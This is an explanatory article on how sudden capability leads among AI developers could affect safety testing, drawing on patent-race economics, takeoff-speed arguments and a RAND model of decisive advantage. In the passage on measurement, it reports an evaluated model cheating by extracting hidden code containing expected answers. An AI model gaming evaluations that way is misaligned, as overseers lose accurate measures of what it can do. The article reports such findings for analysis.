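# Sudden capability leads among AI developers and their effect on safety races

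## What it means for an AI developer to take the lead

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete on how capable their models are and how soon they can release them. Speed can come at the expense of safety, because checking a new model for dangers usually delays its sale. A safety race is competition in which taking care slows developers down, so each has a reason to take less care than it would without rivals. A sudden jump in one firm's capability might start such a race or make one worse, because that firm may hurry to use its advantage and its rivals may hurry to catch up, but the jump might also do neither.

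As of December 2026, three American companies make the most capable publicly available models. They are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes GPT and the ChatGPT assistant, and Google, which makes Gemini. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks (standard tests) into a composite score, the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are further behind. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind that week's best model. It already counted Kimi as the strongest "open-weight" model, meaning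 one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. The three American companies clearly fit this definition, but it is less clear whether the Chinese ones do.

### Leads in models and leads in products

A capability lead is the gap between one developer's best model and its nearest rival's, measured in index points or months. The leader is the developer ahead at a given moment, the follower is the one behind, and overtaking means passing the previous leader on a stated measure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on one index, five points more than its predecessor, which leaves Anthropic about three points ahead.

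The choice of measure matters because tests rank the same models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, but did no better than the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. Changing the questions can also change the gap between models. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

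A developer has a product lead when it offers users a better interface, features, price, or distribution (the channels through which a product reaches people). It can have this lead with or without a better model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the index, but Artificial Analysis also ranks it last of 73 models on cost, at $26.54 per index task, and 72nd on speed, at about 44 minutes per task. A customer with simple work and a tight budget has little reason to choose it. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores eight points lower than Fable 5.2 but matches the score of the older GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of Astra's cost per task, which is the more useful advance for many buyers.

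Displacement means taking most of an established firm's users or revenue. A developer can overtake a rival without displacing it, as an invented example shows. Ten million people pay for an AI assistant. Nine million use Birch and one million use Alder. Birch is the incumbent, meaning the firm that already holds the market, whether or not it has the best technology. Alder then releases a model that scores 70, compared with 64 for Birch's. But Birch's assistant comes with every new phone and already stores its users' documents, so only half a million people switch to Alder in the following year. Alder now has the better model but only 15% of the customers.

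A developer can also displace a rival without overtaking it. Alder could make no technical progress, put a much better interface on last year's model, and win five million of Birch's users. The nearest real comparison is ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when OpenAI gave the public a chat interface to a kind of model it already sold to programmers. Customers may also use several competing services at once, which economists call multihoming. If three million Birch subscribers subscribe to Alder as well, Alder's user count rises fourfold and Birch loses no one.

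A developer can therefore have the best model without having the most customers, and neither lead shows whether it tests less than its rivals. In the invented market, either Alder or Birch could be the one that checks its models less carefully. Alder might rush to win users, or Birch might rush to keep the ones it has.

### When a lead counts as sudden

Every release that tops a ranking is a jump of some size, so deciding which ones are "sudden" requires a way to measure jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers one. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board. The method extends the past trend, finds how far a new result lies above it, and expresses the gain as the years of earlier progress that would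 have produced it. By this measure, computer chess jumped by a bit over five years in 2007. Months are a more convenient unit for frontier AI because developers release new models every few weeks.

Suppose the highest score among available models has risen 1.5 points a month for two years and is now 150. Two months later, a developer releases a model that scores 162. At the earlier rate, the highest score would have been 153, so the new model is 9 points above the trend, or six months of normal progress. A model that scored 154 would also have taken first place, but hardly anyone would call its lead sudden, because it would be only one point above the trend, or about three weeks of progress.

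The surplus over the trend differs from the lead over the nearest rival. If the rival's best model scores 151 on release day, the lead is 11 points, or a little over seven months of progress at the normal rate. The time the rival actually needs to catch up may differ. A rival with a stronger model already in testing may close the gap in one month, while one short of computing power may need a year. A follower can also startle its competitors without moving the frontier much. If the industry's best score is 153, a firm that goes from 140 to 154 in one release improves its own best score by 14 points but raises the industry's by only one.

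Dividing a lead in points by the rate of progress in points per month gives a meaningful lead in months only if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to meet this condition. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, giving more weight to the informative ones, and in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), and practical usefulness may not rise in proportion to the score. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. A ten-point lead therefore meant tasks about four times as long. Epoch AI also warns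 that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, which would make some leads look larger than they are.

Measurement errors can be larger than that. The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is more than four doublings higher and far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR accepted neither as a robust measurement. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An apparent jump of a few months may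 therefore result only from a scoring decision.

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts studies such jumps partly because one party could use a very large one to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly a position from which nobody could dislodge it. But a developer can win customers or frighten a competitor with a six-month lead, and the rarity of century-sized jumps is only weak evidence about how common those shorter leads are.

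### What safety testing involves

Safety testing checks for dangerous abilities, misuse and misbehaviour before a developer releases a model or uses it internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the range. Anthropic concluded from its tests that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. Other tests covered automated AI research, breaking into software, harmful requests from users, and alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend.

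The results shape what the company then sells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Some checks have to come well before any sale. The safety plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with containment during research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse when outsiders get it.

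Developers do most of the safety evaluation of their own models and decide whether to release them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outside evaluators provide a partial check. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and its own tests over ten business days of access. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also had ten business days, ran five tasks, and did not try to assess alignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose assessors work on site (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). None of these evaluators can block a release on its own authority, and METR noted that OpenAI could legally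 have blocked conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that rested on non-public information.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try known tricks, which mostly turns up obvious problems. They usually need more time to design a new test, build the software a model needs to show its full ability on a task, or repeat a failed run. A short window therefore risks a false negative, in which evaluators miss an ability the model has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper also acknowledges that long windows have drawbacks, since they take up the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and may leave evaluators with a version that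 differs from the one customers get.

Actual testing windows have often been shorter. The blogger miclchen collected published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with an AI model's help and some spot checks. For recent models, the figures range from three working days, for Britain's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.6, to three weeks, for METR with GPT-5. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Many developers publish no figure, so the list may not be typical. Outsiders also can't work out testing time from published dates alone. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. But METR had seen an early version, and the seven weeks in between may have gone to further training as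 much as to checks.

A developer that looks hard for problems may lose time both finding them and fixing them. When OpenAI saw signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack, it ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the model needed stronger safeguards.

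### What testing costs a leader

Suppose a developer finishes a model that no rival will match for ten weeks. If it releases the model immediately, it leads alone for all ten weeks. If it first tests the model for four weeks, the 20 business days in the European code, testing uses up 40% of the lead and six weeks remain. The same tests would use up 10% of a 40-week lead. They would use up all of a three-week lead, and the rival would release first.

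If each week in the lead brings in an extra $10 million, a developer that spends four weeks testing gives up $40 million, whether its lead is ten weeks or 40. A long lead makes testing easier to afford, but skipping the tests saves the same amount. A shorter lead increases the risk of losing first place altogether, which matters most when being first brings a lasting benefit, such as customers who never leave.

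The 40% figure also depends on the rival releasing its own model untested in week 10. If the rival tests for four weeks too, the first model comes out in week 4 and the second in week 14, so the leader keeps its ten-week lead. Testing weakens a developer's position only to the extent that it tests longer than its competitors. This is why competition affects how long developers test, and why they might gain from an agreement that all of them test.

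The worry about sudden leads combines three claims: that large jumps happen, that jumps win markets, and that the prospect of either makes developers cut testing. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Developers may progress so evenly that none gets more than a few weeks ahead. A firm may jump far ahead and find, like Alder, that customers stay with its rivals. Or jumps may happen and win markets, but developers may test as long as before because they fear a scandal or a regulator more than a month's delay. Developers may also cut testing even if the other two claims are false, since a developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to jump ahead and take its customers has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

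## Economic models of when a follower overtakes a leader

Economists have studied leaders and followers mainly through patent races, in which firms try to make the same invention and the first to succeed gets the sole right to use it. AI developers do not compete for a single patent, but they face some of the same choices about how hard to compete. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. The models differ largely on whether an incumbent that stops investing keeps its current profit or loses most of it to a rival.

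### Paying to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent will usually pay more for an invention than an entrant will. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) explains their argument as an auction in which an incumbent and an entrant bid for a patent that would let the entrant into the market. Each firm's bid is the most it would spend on research, and only the winner pays.

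Suppose an incumbent monopolist and a potential entrant bid for an invention that the entrant needs to compete. The incumbent earns 10 as a monopolist, but each firm would earn 4 if they competed, because competition pushes prices down. The entrant would gain 4 from the invention, so it bids up to 4. The incumbent would lose 6 if the entrant got it, so it bids up to 6. The incumbent wins at a price of about 4 and keeps about 6, which is more than the 4 it would earn with a competitor. In this strategy, which economists call pre-emption, the incumbent buys the invention to keep it from its rival and may never use it. The result holds whenever monopoly profit exceeds the two competitors' combined profits, since 10 > 4 + 4 means that 10 − 4 > 4.

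Pre-emption gets expensive when there are several ways into the market. If either of two patents would let the entrant in, the incumbent has to buy both at 4 each. It would pay 8 to protect 6, so it does better to accept a competitor. Vickers also writes that "a preemptor's work is never done", since new openings may keep arriving.

Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that their argument assumes the winner of a patent cannot sell it. Suppose the entrant could win the patent and sell it to the incumbent for 5. Winning is then worth 5 to both firms, because the entrant would receive that price and the incumbent would avoid paying it. The firm that does research more cheaply therefore wins. Vickers accepts the logic but thinks competition law would usually block a sale that preserved a monopoly.

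The auction is also unrealistic because it charges only the winner, whereas a firm that loses a research race has still spent its money. If both firms must pay, the incumbent's spending depends heavily on who commits first. If the incumbent does, it has to spend 4 to keep the entrant out. If the entrant has to commit first, it stays out because it knows the incumbent would spend up to 6, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing.

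### The replacement effect

Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962, concluding that the incentive to invent "is less under monopolistic than under competitive conditions" (quoted by the Minneapolis Fed). A monopolist's better product takes sales from its own old one, which is called the replacement effect. If the old product earns 6 and the new one would earn 10, the monopolist gains 4 by inventing it, whereas a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain 10. Arrow assumed that no outsider could use the invention to compete with the monopolist, while Gilbert and Newbery's argument depends on that threat.

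Jennifer Reinganum put the replacement effect and the threat into one model in 1983. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that when invention is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. Neither firm can just buy the invention. Each chooses how much research to do, and more research raises its yearly chance of success. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of them succeeds. In the clearest case the invention is "drastic", so much better that the winner takes the entire market and the loser earns nothing.

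Let the incumbent succeed at rate a per year and the entrant at rate b. The prize is worth V, the old product earns π a year, the interest rate is r, and research at rate x costs c(x) a year. The race is then worth:

- to the entrant: (bV − c(b)) / (a + b + r)
- to the incumbent: (π + aV − c(a)) / (a + b + r)

A firm that succeeds gets V but gives up the value of still being in the race. Each firm therefore adds research until the cost of a little more equals V minus that value. Still being in the race is worth more to the incumbent, because it earns the profit π until a firm succeeds, so the incumbent does less research than the follower.

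For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, the incumbent's old product earns 0.54 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and research with a success rate of x a year costs 50x² a year. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own research alone, the race is worth 4 to the incumbent and 2 to the entrant. The incumbent succeeds at a rate of 6% a year and the entrant at 8%, so the entrant wins the next product four times in seven, even though the incumbent is richer.

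The size of the jump largely determines which incentive is stronger. With a drastic invention, the incumbent stands to lose its entire profit of 10 and the entrant stands to gain the same amount, so the incumbent has no extra reason to outbid its rival and only the replacement effect remains. With a smaller invention, the incumbent has 6 at stake and the entrant has 4, as in the auction, and this difference can outweigh the replacement effect. Reinganum's result also holds for some inventions that are slightly less than drastic.

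Reinganum attributed the disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty, but Vickers considers that explanation overstated. Gilbert and Newbery replied with an example in which the outcome of research is certain and the firms move at the same time, yet the entrant is still more likely to win. Whether the incumbent can commit first also matters. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* found that an incumbent that can commit first invests more than any outsider as long as entry is free. If it held back to protect the profits from its old product, other firms would enter and end those profits anyway.

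### When a small lead ends the race

In the auction, each firm makes only one decision. Real competitors watch each other and adjust, which can make a small lead decisive. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between two firms, one of which starts slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of success grows with its accumulated experience. A firm racing alone could expect a profit, but two firms that both stayed to the end would expect losses.

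Under those conditions the follower drops out at once, however short the leader's head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a competitor. It would then never quit, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything now, even though its chance of making the discovery first may be nearly as good as the leader's. To stay in, it needs some prospect of leapfrogging, which means passing the leader in accumulated progress.

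A follower can leapfrog the leader when firms learn about each other's progress late. Fudenberg and colleagues showed this with a model of a race measured in steps. The model is easiest to solve by working backwards from the finish. Suppose the prize is worth 20. Each month a firm can stop, walk one step at a cost of 1, or run two steps at a cost of 3, and it finds out what its rival did only afterwards. If both firms reach the finish in the same month, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

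When both firms are one step from the finish, both run, because a firm that walked would lose to one that ran past the line. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 10 − 3 = 7.

Now suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. The follower can tie by running if the leader walks, but if the leader also runs, the follower pays 3 and loses. Both firms randomize, because the follower would chase a leader that always walked, and the leader could save money by walking if the follower always quit. In equilibrium the leader walks 30% of the time, which makes the follower's average reward from chasing (0.3 × 10) equal to its cost of 3. The follower quits 80% of the time. On average the position is worth 17 to the leader and nothing to the follower.

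When the leader has two steps left and the follower has four, the follower's best hope this month is to run while the leader walks, which leaves the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. That position is worth nothing to the follower, so it gives up immediately rather than pay 3 to run, and the leader walks the rest of the way. The same reasoning applies to longer races. A follower two steps behind quits, a follower one step behind may gamble, and firms that are level near the finish both run. A larger prize does not persuade a follower two steps behind to keep racing.

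In this model, a follower tolerates a larger gap when firms take longer to learn of each other's progress. If they learned of it twice as often, a follower would compete only when it was within half a step. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead becomes enough to end the race. Secrecy about progress therefore keeps followers competing.

Chance can have the same effect. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied a race with a research stage followed by a development stage. A firm with less experience may finish the research first, and the former leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the follower leaves at the start, tries for a limited time, or stays until the leader completes the research.

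### Other reasons for giving up

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race often behaves as if it had no rival. A firm that values the prize more, is more patient or turns money into progress more efficiently can make its rival quit, even when it starts further from the finish. The rival quits because it knows the stronger firm would outdo any effort worth making.

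Vickers also analysed an incumbent that wants only to keep the entrant from getting the invention. It only has to be close enough to the finish that it could credibly beat the entrant if the entrant tried. The entrant then gives up, the incumbent stops too, and nobody makes the invention. This can work even when the incumbent is further from the finish, less efficient and less motivated than the entrant.

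Followers less often give up entirely in models with continuing uncertainty. Vickers analysed a tug-of-war in which a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Effort drops sharply once one firm leads, but both keep trying until the end. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) reports that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, with both firms speeding up if the follower catches the leader. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found some support for this pattern in the laboratory, where randomly paired people in simulated patent races made the most effort on average when they were tied.

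If AI developers behave as these models predict, a sudden lead could slow the race. A follower that falls far behind would ease off, and the leader could then ease off too. A jump that brings a follower level with the leader would make both push harder. In these models, however, effort means research spending, and firms don't separately choose how carefully to test.

### Level firms and laggards

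Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for a similar pattern across whole industries. They followed 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition up to roughly the middle of the range and then fell. Because innovation can itself affect competition, they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same inverted U.

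Aghion and colleagues' explanation depends on whether firms are level. Level firms in a price war earn nothing, so each gains a lot by getting one step ahead. A laggard gains less by catching up, because it would only join the price war. Suppose a leader keeps half of its revenue as profit and a laggard can catch up only through its own research. If level firms collude fully on price, the model's formulas give each of them an innovation rate of 0.71, compared with 0.52 for a laggard. If level firms instead compete away all their profits, their rate rises to 1.00 and the laggard's falls to 0.41. Industries then spend more time with one firm ahead, which is why strong competition can lower innovation overall. The British data also showed wider technology gaps in more competitive industries.

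The model by Aghion and colleagues provides limited evidence about distant followers. It assumes that a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The claim that firms far behind stop trying therefore rests mainly on the race models. The leader in Aghion and colleagues' model also does no research, since another step would gain it nothing, whereas the leading AI developers plainly do research.

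### Which assumptions fit AI developers

AI developers can test a rival's model once it is on sale, but not while the rival is using it only internally, so they learn of each other's progress late. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two AI firms with such a delay and found that a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. AI is therefore closer to the race with late information than to the one in which any head start is decisive. A follower won't give up because of a lead it hasn't seen, and a leader may not notice that a follower is about to pass it.

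Chance also matters a lot, because developers can't be sure how good a new model will be until they have trained and tested it. Each generation gives a follower another opportunity to get ahead, as the research stage does in the two-stage race. A follower may even prefer a risky approach that usually fails, because a reliable one would still leave it behind.

The patent is the part of patent-race models that fits AI development worst, because a patent race has one winner and the loser gets nothing. A developer with the second-best AI model can still sell it, and the owner of the best model has no exclusive right to its level of capability. Fudenberg and colleagues' result that a small head start can make a follower give up requires a market too small for two firms to compete in profitably. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all continue to compete at the frontier, so none of them seems to think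 so far that a modest deficit makes the race hopeless. This could change if AI systems that speed up AI research made an early lead grow by itself.

AI development is better compared to a series of races than to a single one. Vickers found that fierce price competition can help the leader stay ahead in such a series. Suppose the leader can supply a unit for 8 and the laggard for 10, and a new technology would cut the winner's cost to 5. The winner can charge just under its rival's cost, so the leader would earn about 5 a unit if it won, while the laggard would earn only about 3. The leader has more to gain and so tends to win again. When price competition is milder and the improvement is small, the laggard can have more to gain, and the lead may change hands repeatedly. AI developers compete on price, but their models also differ in quality and speed, which softens the price competition.

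Incumbent AI companies differ in how much they stand to lose. Google earns money from a search business that AI assistants might replace, so both the replacement effect and the incentive to pre-empt apply to it. A company that sells only AI models has less to lose by replacing its own older model, especially if a rival would soon make that model obsolete. In the worked version of Reinganum's model, the old profits add 2.25 to the value of staying in the race. If both firms' success rates were ten times higher, so that one of them succeeded every eight or nine months on average, the same profits would add only 0.36. An incumbent therefore gains less from holding back a better product when the field is moving faster.

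## Whether automated AI research could make a lead permanent

In a patent race, a firm's progress depends on its spending and its luck. An AI developer's progress can also depend on its product, because AI models can do research. If a better model speeds up its developer's research, the leader improves faster than its followers, and a small lead could grow without limit.

The best-known version of this argument is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared the usual lag between competing projects with the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If takeoff lasts weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project finishes before the second one starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it together. The first to finish might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough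 technological and other superiority to take over the world.

### A three-month lag at two speeds

Suppose there are two invented developers, Alder and Birch, and Alder is three months ahead. An "old month" is the progress that human researchers make in a month. If both developers keep progressing at that speed, Alder stays three old months ahead, and Birch reaches each level of capability three months after Alder.

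Now suppose that above a certain level of capability, a developer's models take over the research and it runs ten times as fast. Alder reaches that level today. Birch gets there in three months, by which time Alder has made 30 old months of progress. From then on both run at the new speed, so the gap in capability stays at 30 old months and the delay stays at three months. The outcome is very different if both speed up on the same day, or if only Alder ever does:

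| Who runs ten times as fast | Alder's lead after a year, in old months | Time Birch then needs to reach Alder's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 months |
| Both, from the same day | 3 | 9 days |
| Each, on reaching the threshold | 30 | 3 months |
| Alder only | 111 | over 9 years |

Birch falls further behind in time only if Alder alone speeds up. If each developer speeds up when it reaches the threshold, Alder has a much larger advantage in capability, but it must use that advantage within three months to make its lead permanent, for example by buying up the supply of chips. If research kept accelerating past ten times the old speed, the capability gap would keep growing, but Birch would still pass every milestone three months after Alder.

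Bostrom's comparison also fits this example. If takeoff requires progress that would take 60 months at the old speed, it lasts six months at ten times that speed, and Birch starts when Alder is halfway through. At a hundred times the old speed, takeoff lasts 18 days, and Alder finishes more than two months before Birch starts.

### Gradual progress and leaks

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that AI progress would be continuous. In his view, before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects, so rivals and governments will have time to respond. According to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), many people conclude from this that AI development will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading technology among many projects. They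 expect other projects to be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner and to form coalitions against it.

Kokotajlo replied that gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo's later reassessment, describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A lead of 3 years at the slower speed, or 0.3 years at the faster, would equal about 30 years of progress at the old rate. Kokotajlo thought leads of this size had historically been enough for one state to dominate. The leading project could preserve its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

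The argument fails if leaks speed up at least as much as research does. Suppose that rivals learn of each of the leader's discoveries after one year. If research becomes ten times as fast and leaks do not, a year of secrecy protects ten years of progress at the old pace. If leaks also become ten times as fast, each discovery stays secret for about five weeks, which protects only one year of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo later called one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

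AI companies try to prevent leaks of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Computing power and experiments

Even with no leaks, speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because models also need computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall growth while compute grows at its usual rate. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each supplies half of normal growth, algorithms have to improve three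 times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

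On the same assumptions, the tenfold speed-up in the example would require algorithms to improve 19 times as fast, which would take 361 times as much labour unless the developer also got more compute. A follower with four times the leader's experiment compute could match its rate of discovery with a quarter of the labour. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, since each better model speeds up work on the next one, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

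### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A leader might also use its income to buy the compute it lacks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes this possibility in a model built at RAND. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback enlarges until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. The model compares a leading economy with a follower by how good their AI is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

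Three feedback loops can widen the gap:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up AI research.
- **Development flywheel:** wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the better AI is then deployed more widely.
- **Hardware moat:** income from AI pays for hardware, which allows more deployment and so more learning and income.

Other forces close the gap, mainly the spread of knowledge, the saturation of markets and rivals' investment. The simplest version of the model has plentiful hardware and no remaining head start. Let T be the technology gap and D the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale:

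- yearly change in T = aT + bD
- yearly change in D = cT + dD

If a or d is negative, the corresponding gap tends to close by itself, while b and c measure how much each gap adds to the other's growth. Both gaps shrink to zero only if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so that ad is 0.04 and either gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If they are both 0.9, bc is 0.81 and the gaps eventually double every year, even though neither would grow by itself.

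In an intelligence explosion, a is positive. Sytsma always keeps d negative, so the product ad is then negative and the lead grows however weak the other links are. Limited hardware can slow this growth, but it can also protect a leader that earns enough to build capacity faster than its rival.

Nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, so Sytsma ran it with thousands of random combinations and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still widening. In a post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that this happened in 40% to 60% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. The median time to reach that point was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

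These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The simulation draws *a* uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so five runs in eight start with technology that reinforces itself. Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% involved such self-reinforcement. Only 82 of 4,000 runs reached it by accumulation alone, nearly all of them through the hardware moat.

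Sytsma gets the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that only the leader has automated AI research, that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after imitation. If the follower automated its research at the same time, this reason for a positive a would largely disappear. Sytsma also notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

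The source of the lead also affects whether a follower can respond. In one test, once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its ability to expand. This prevented the hundredfold gap in over 90% of the accumulation cases but only 12% of the intelligence-explosion cases. Weak early action worked better than strong late action.

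The model describes whole economies and assumes that AI works reliably and can completely replace human labour. It may apply less well to companies, because an AI company's rivals can raise money from investors even when they earn much less, which weakens the link between current income and future hardware.

### The evidence on automated research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is a judgment, because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving AI.) His projection assumes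 that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first.

Staff estimates are weaker evidence. Cotra reports that Anthropic employees informally estimated that internal models sped them up about twelvefold. But when METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because people estimate such effects poorly. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

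METR examined both effort and results at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the measurement mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

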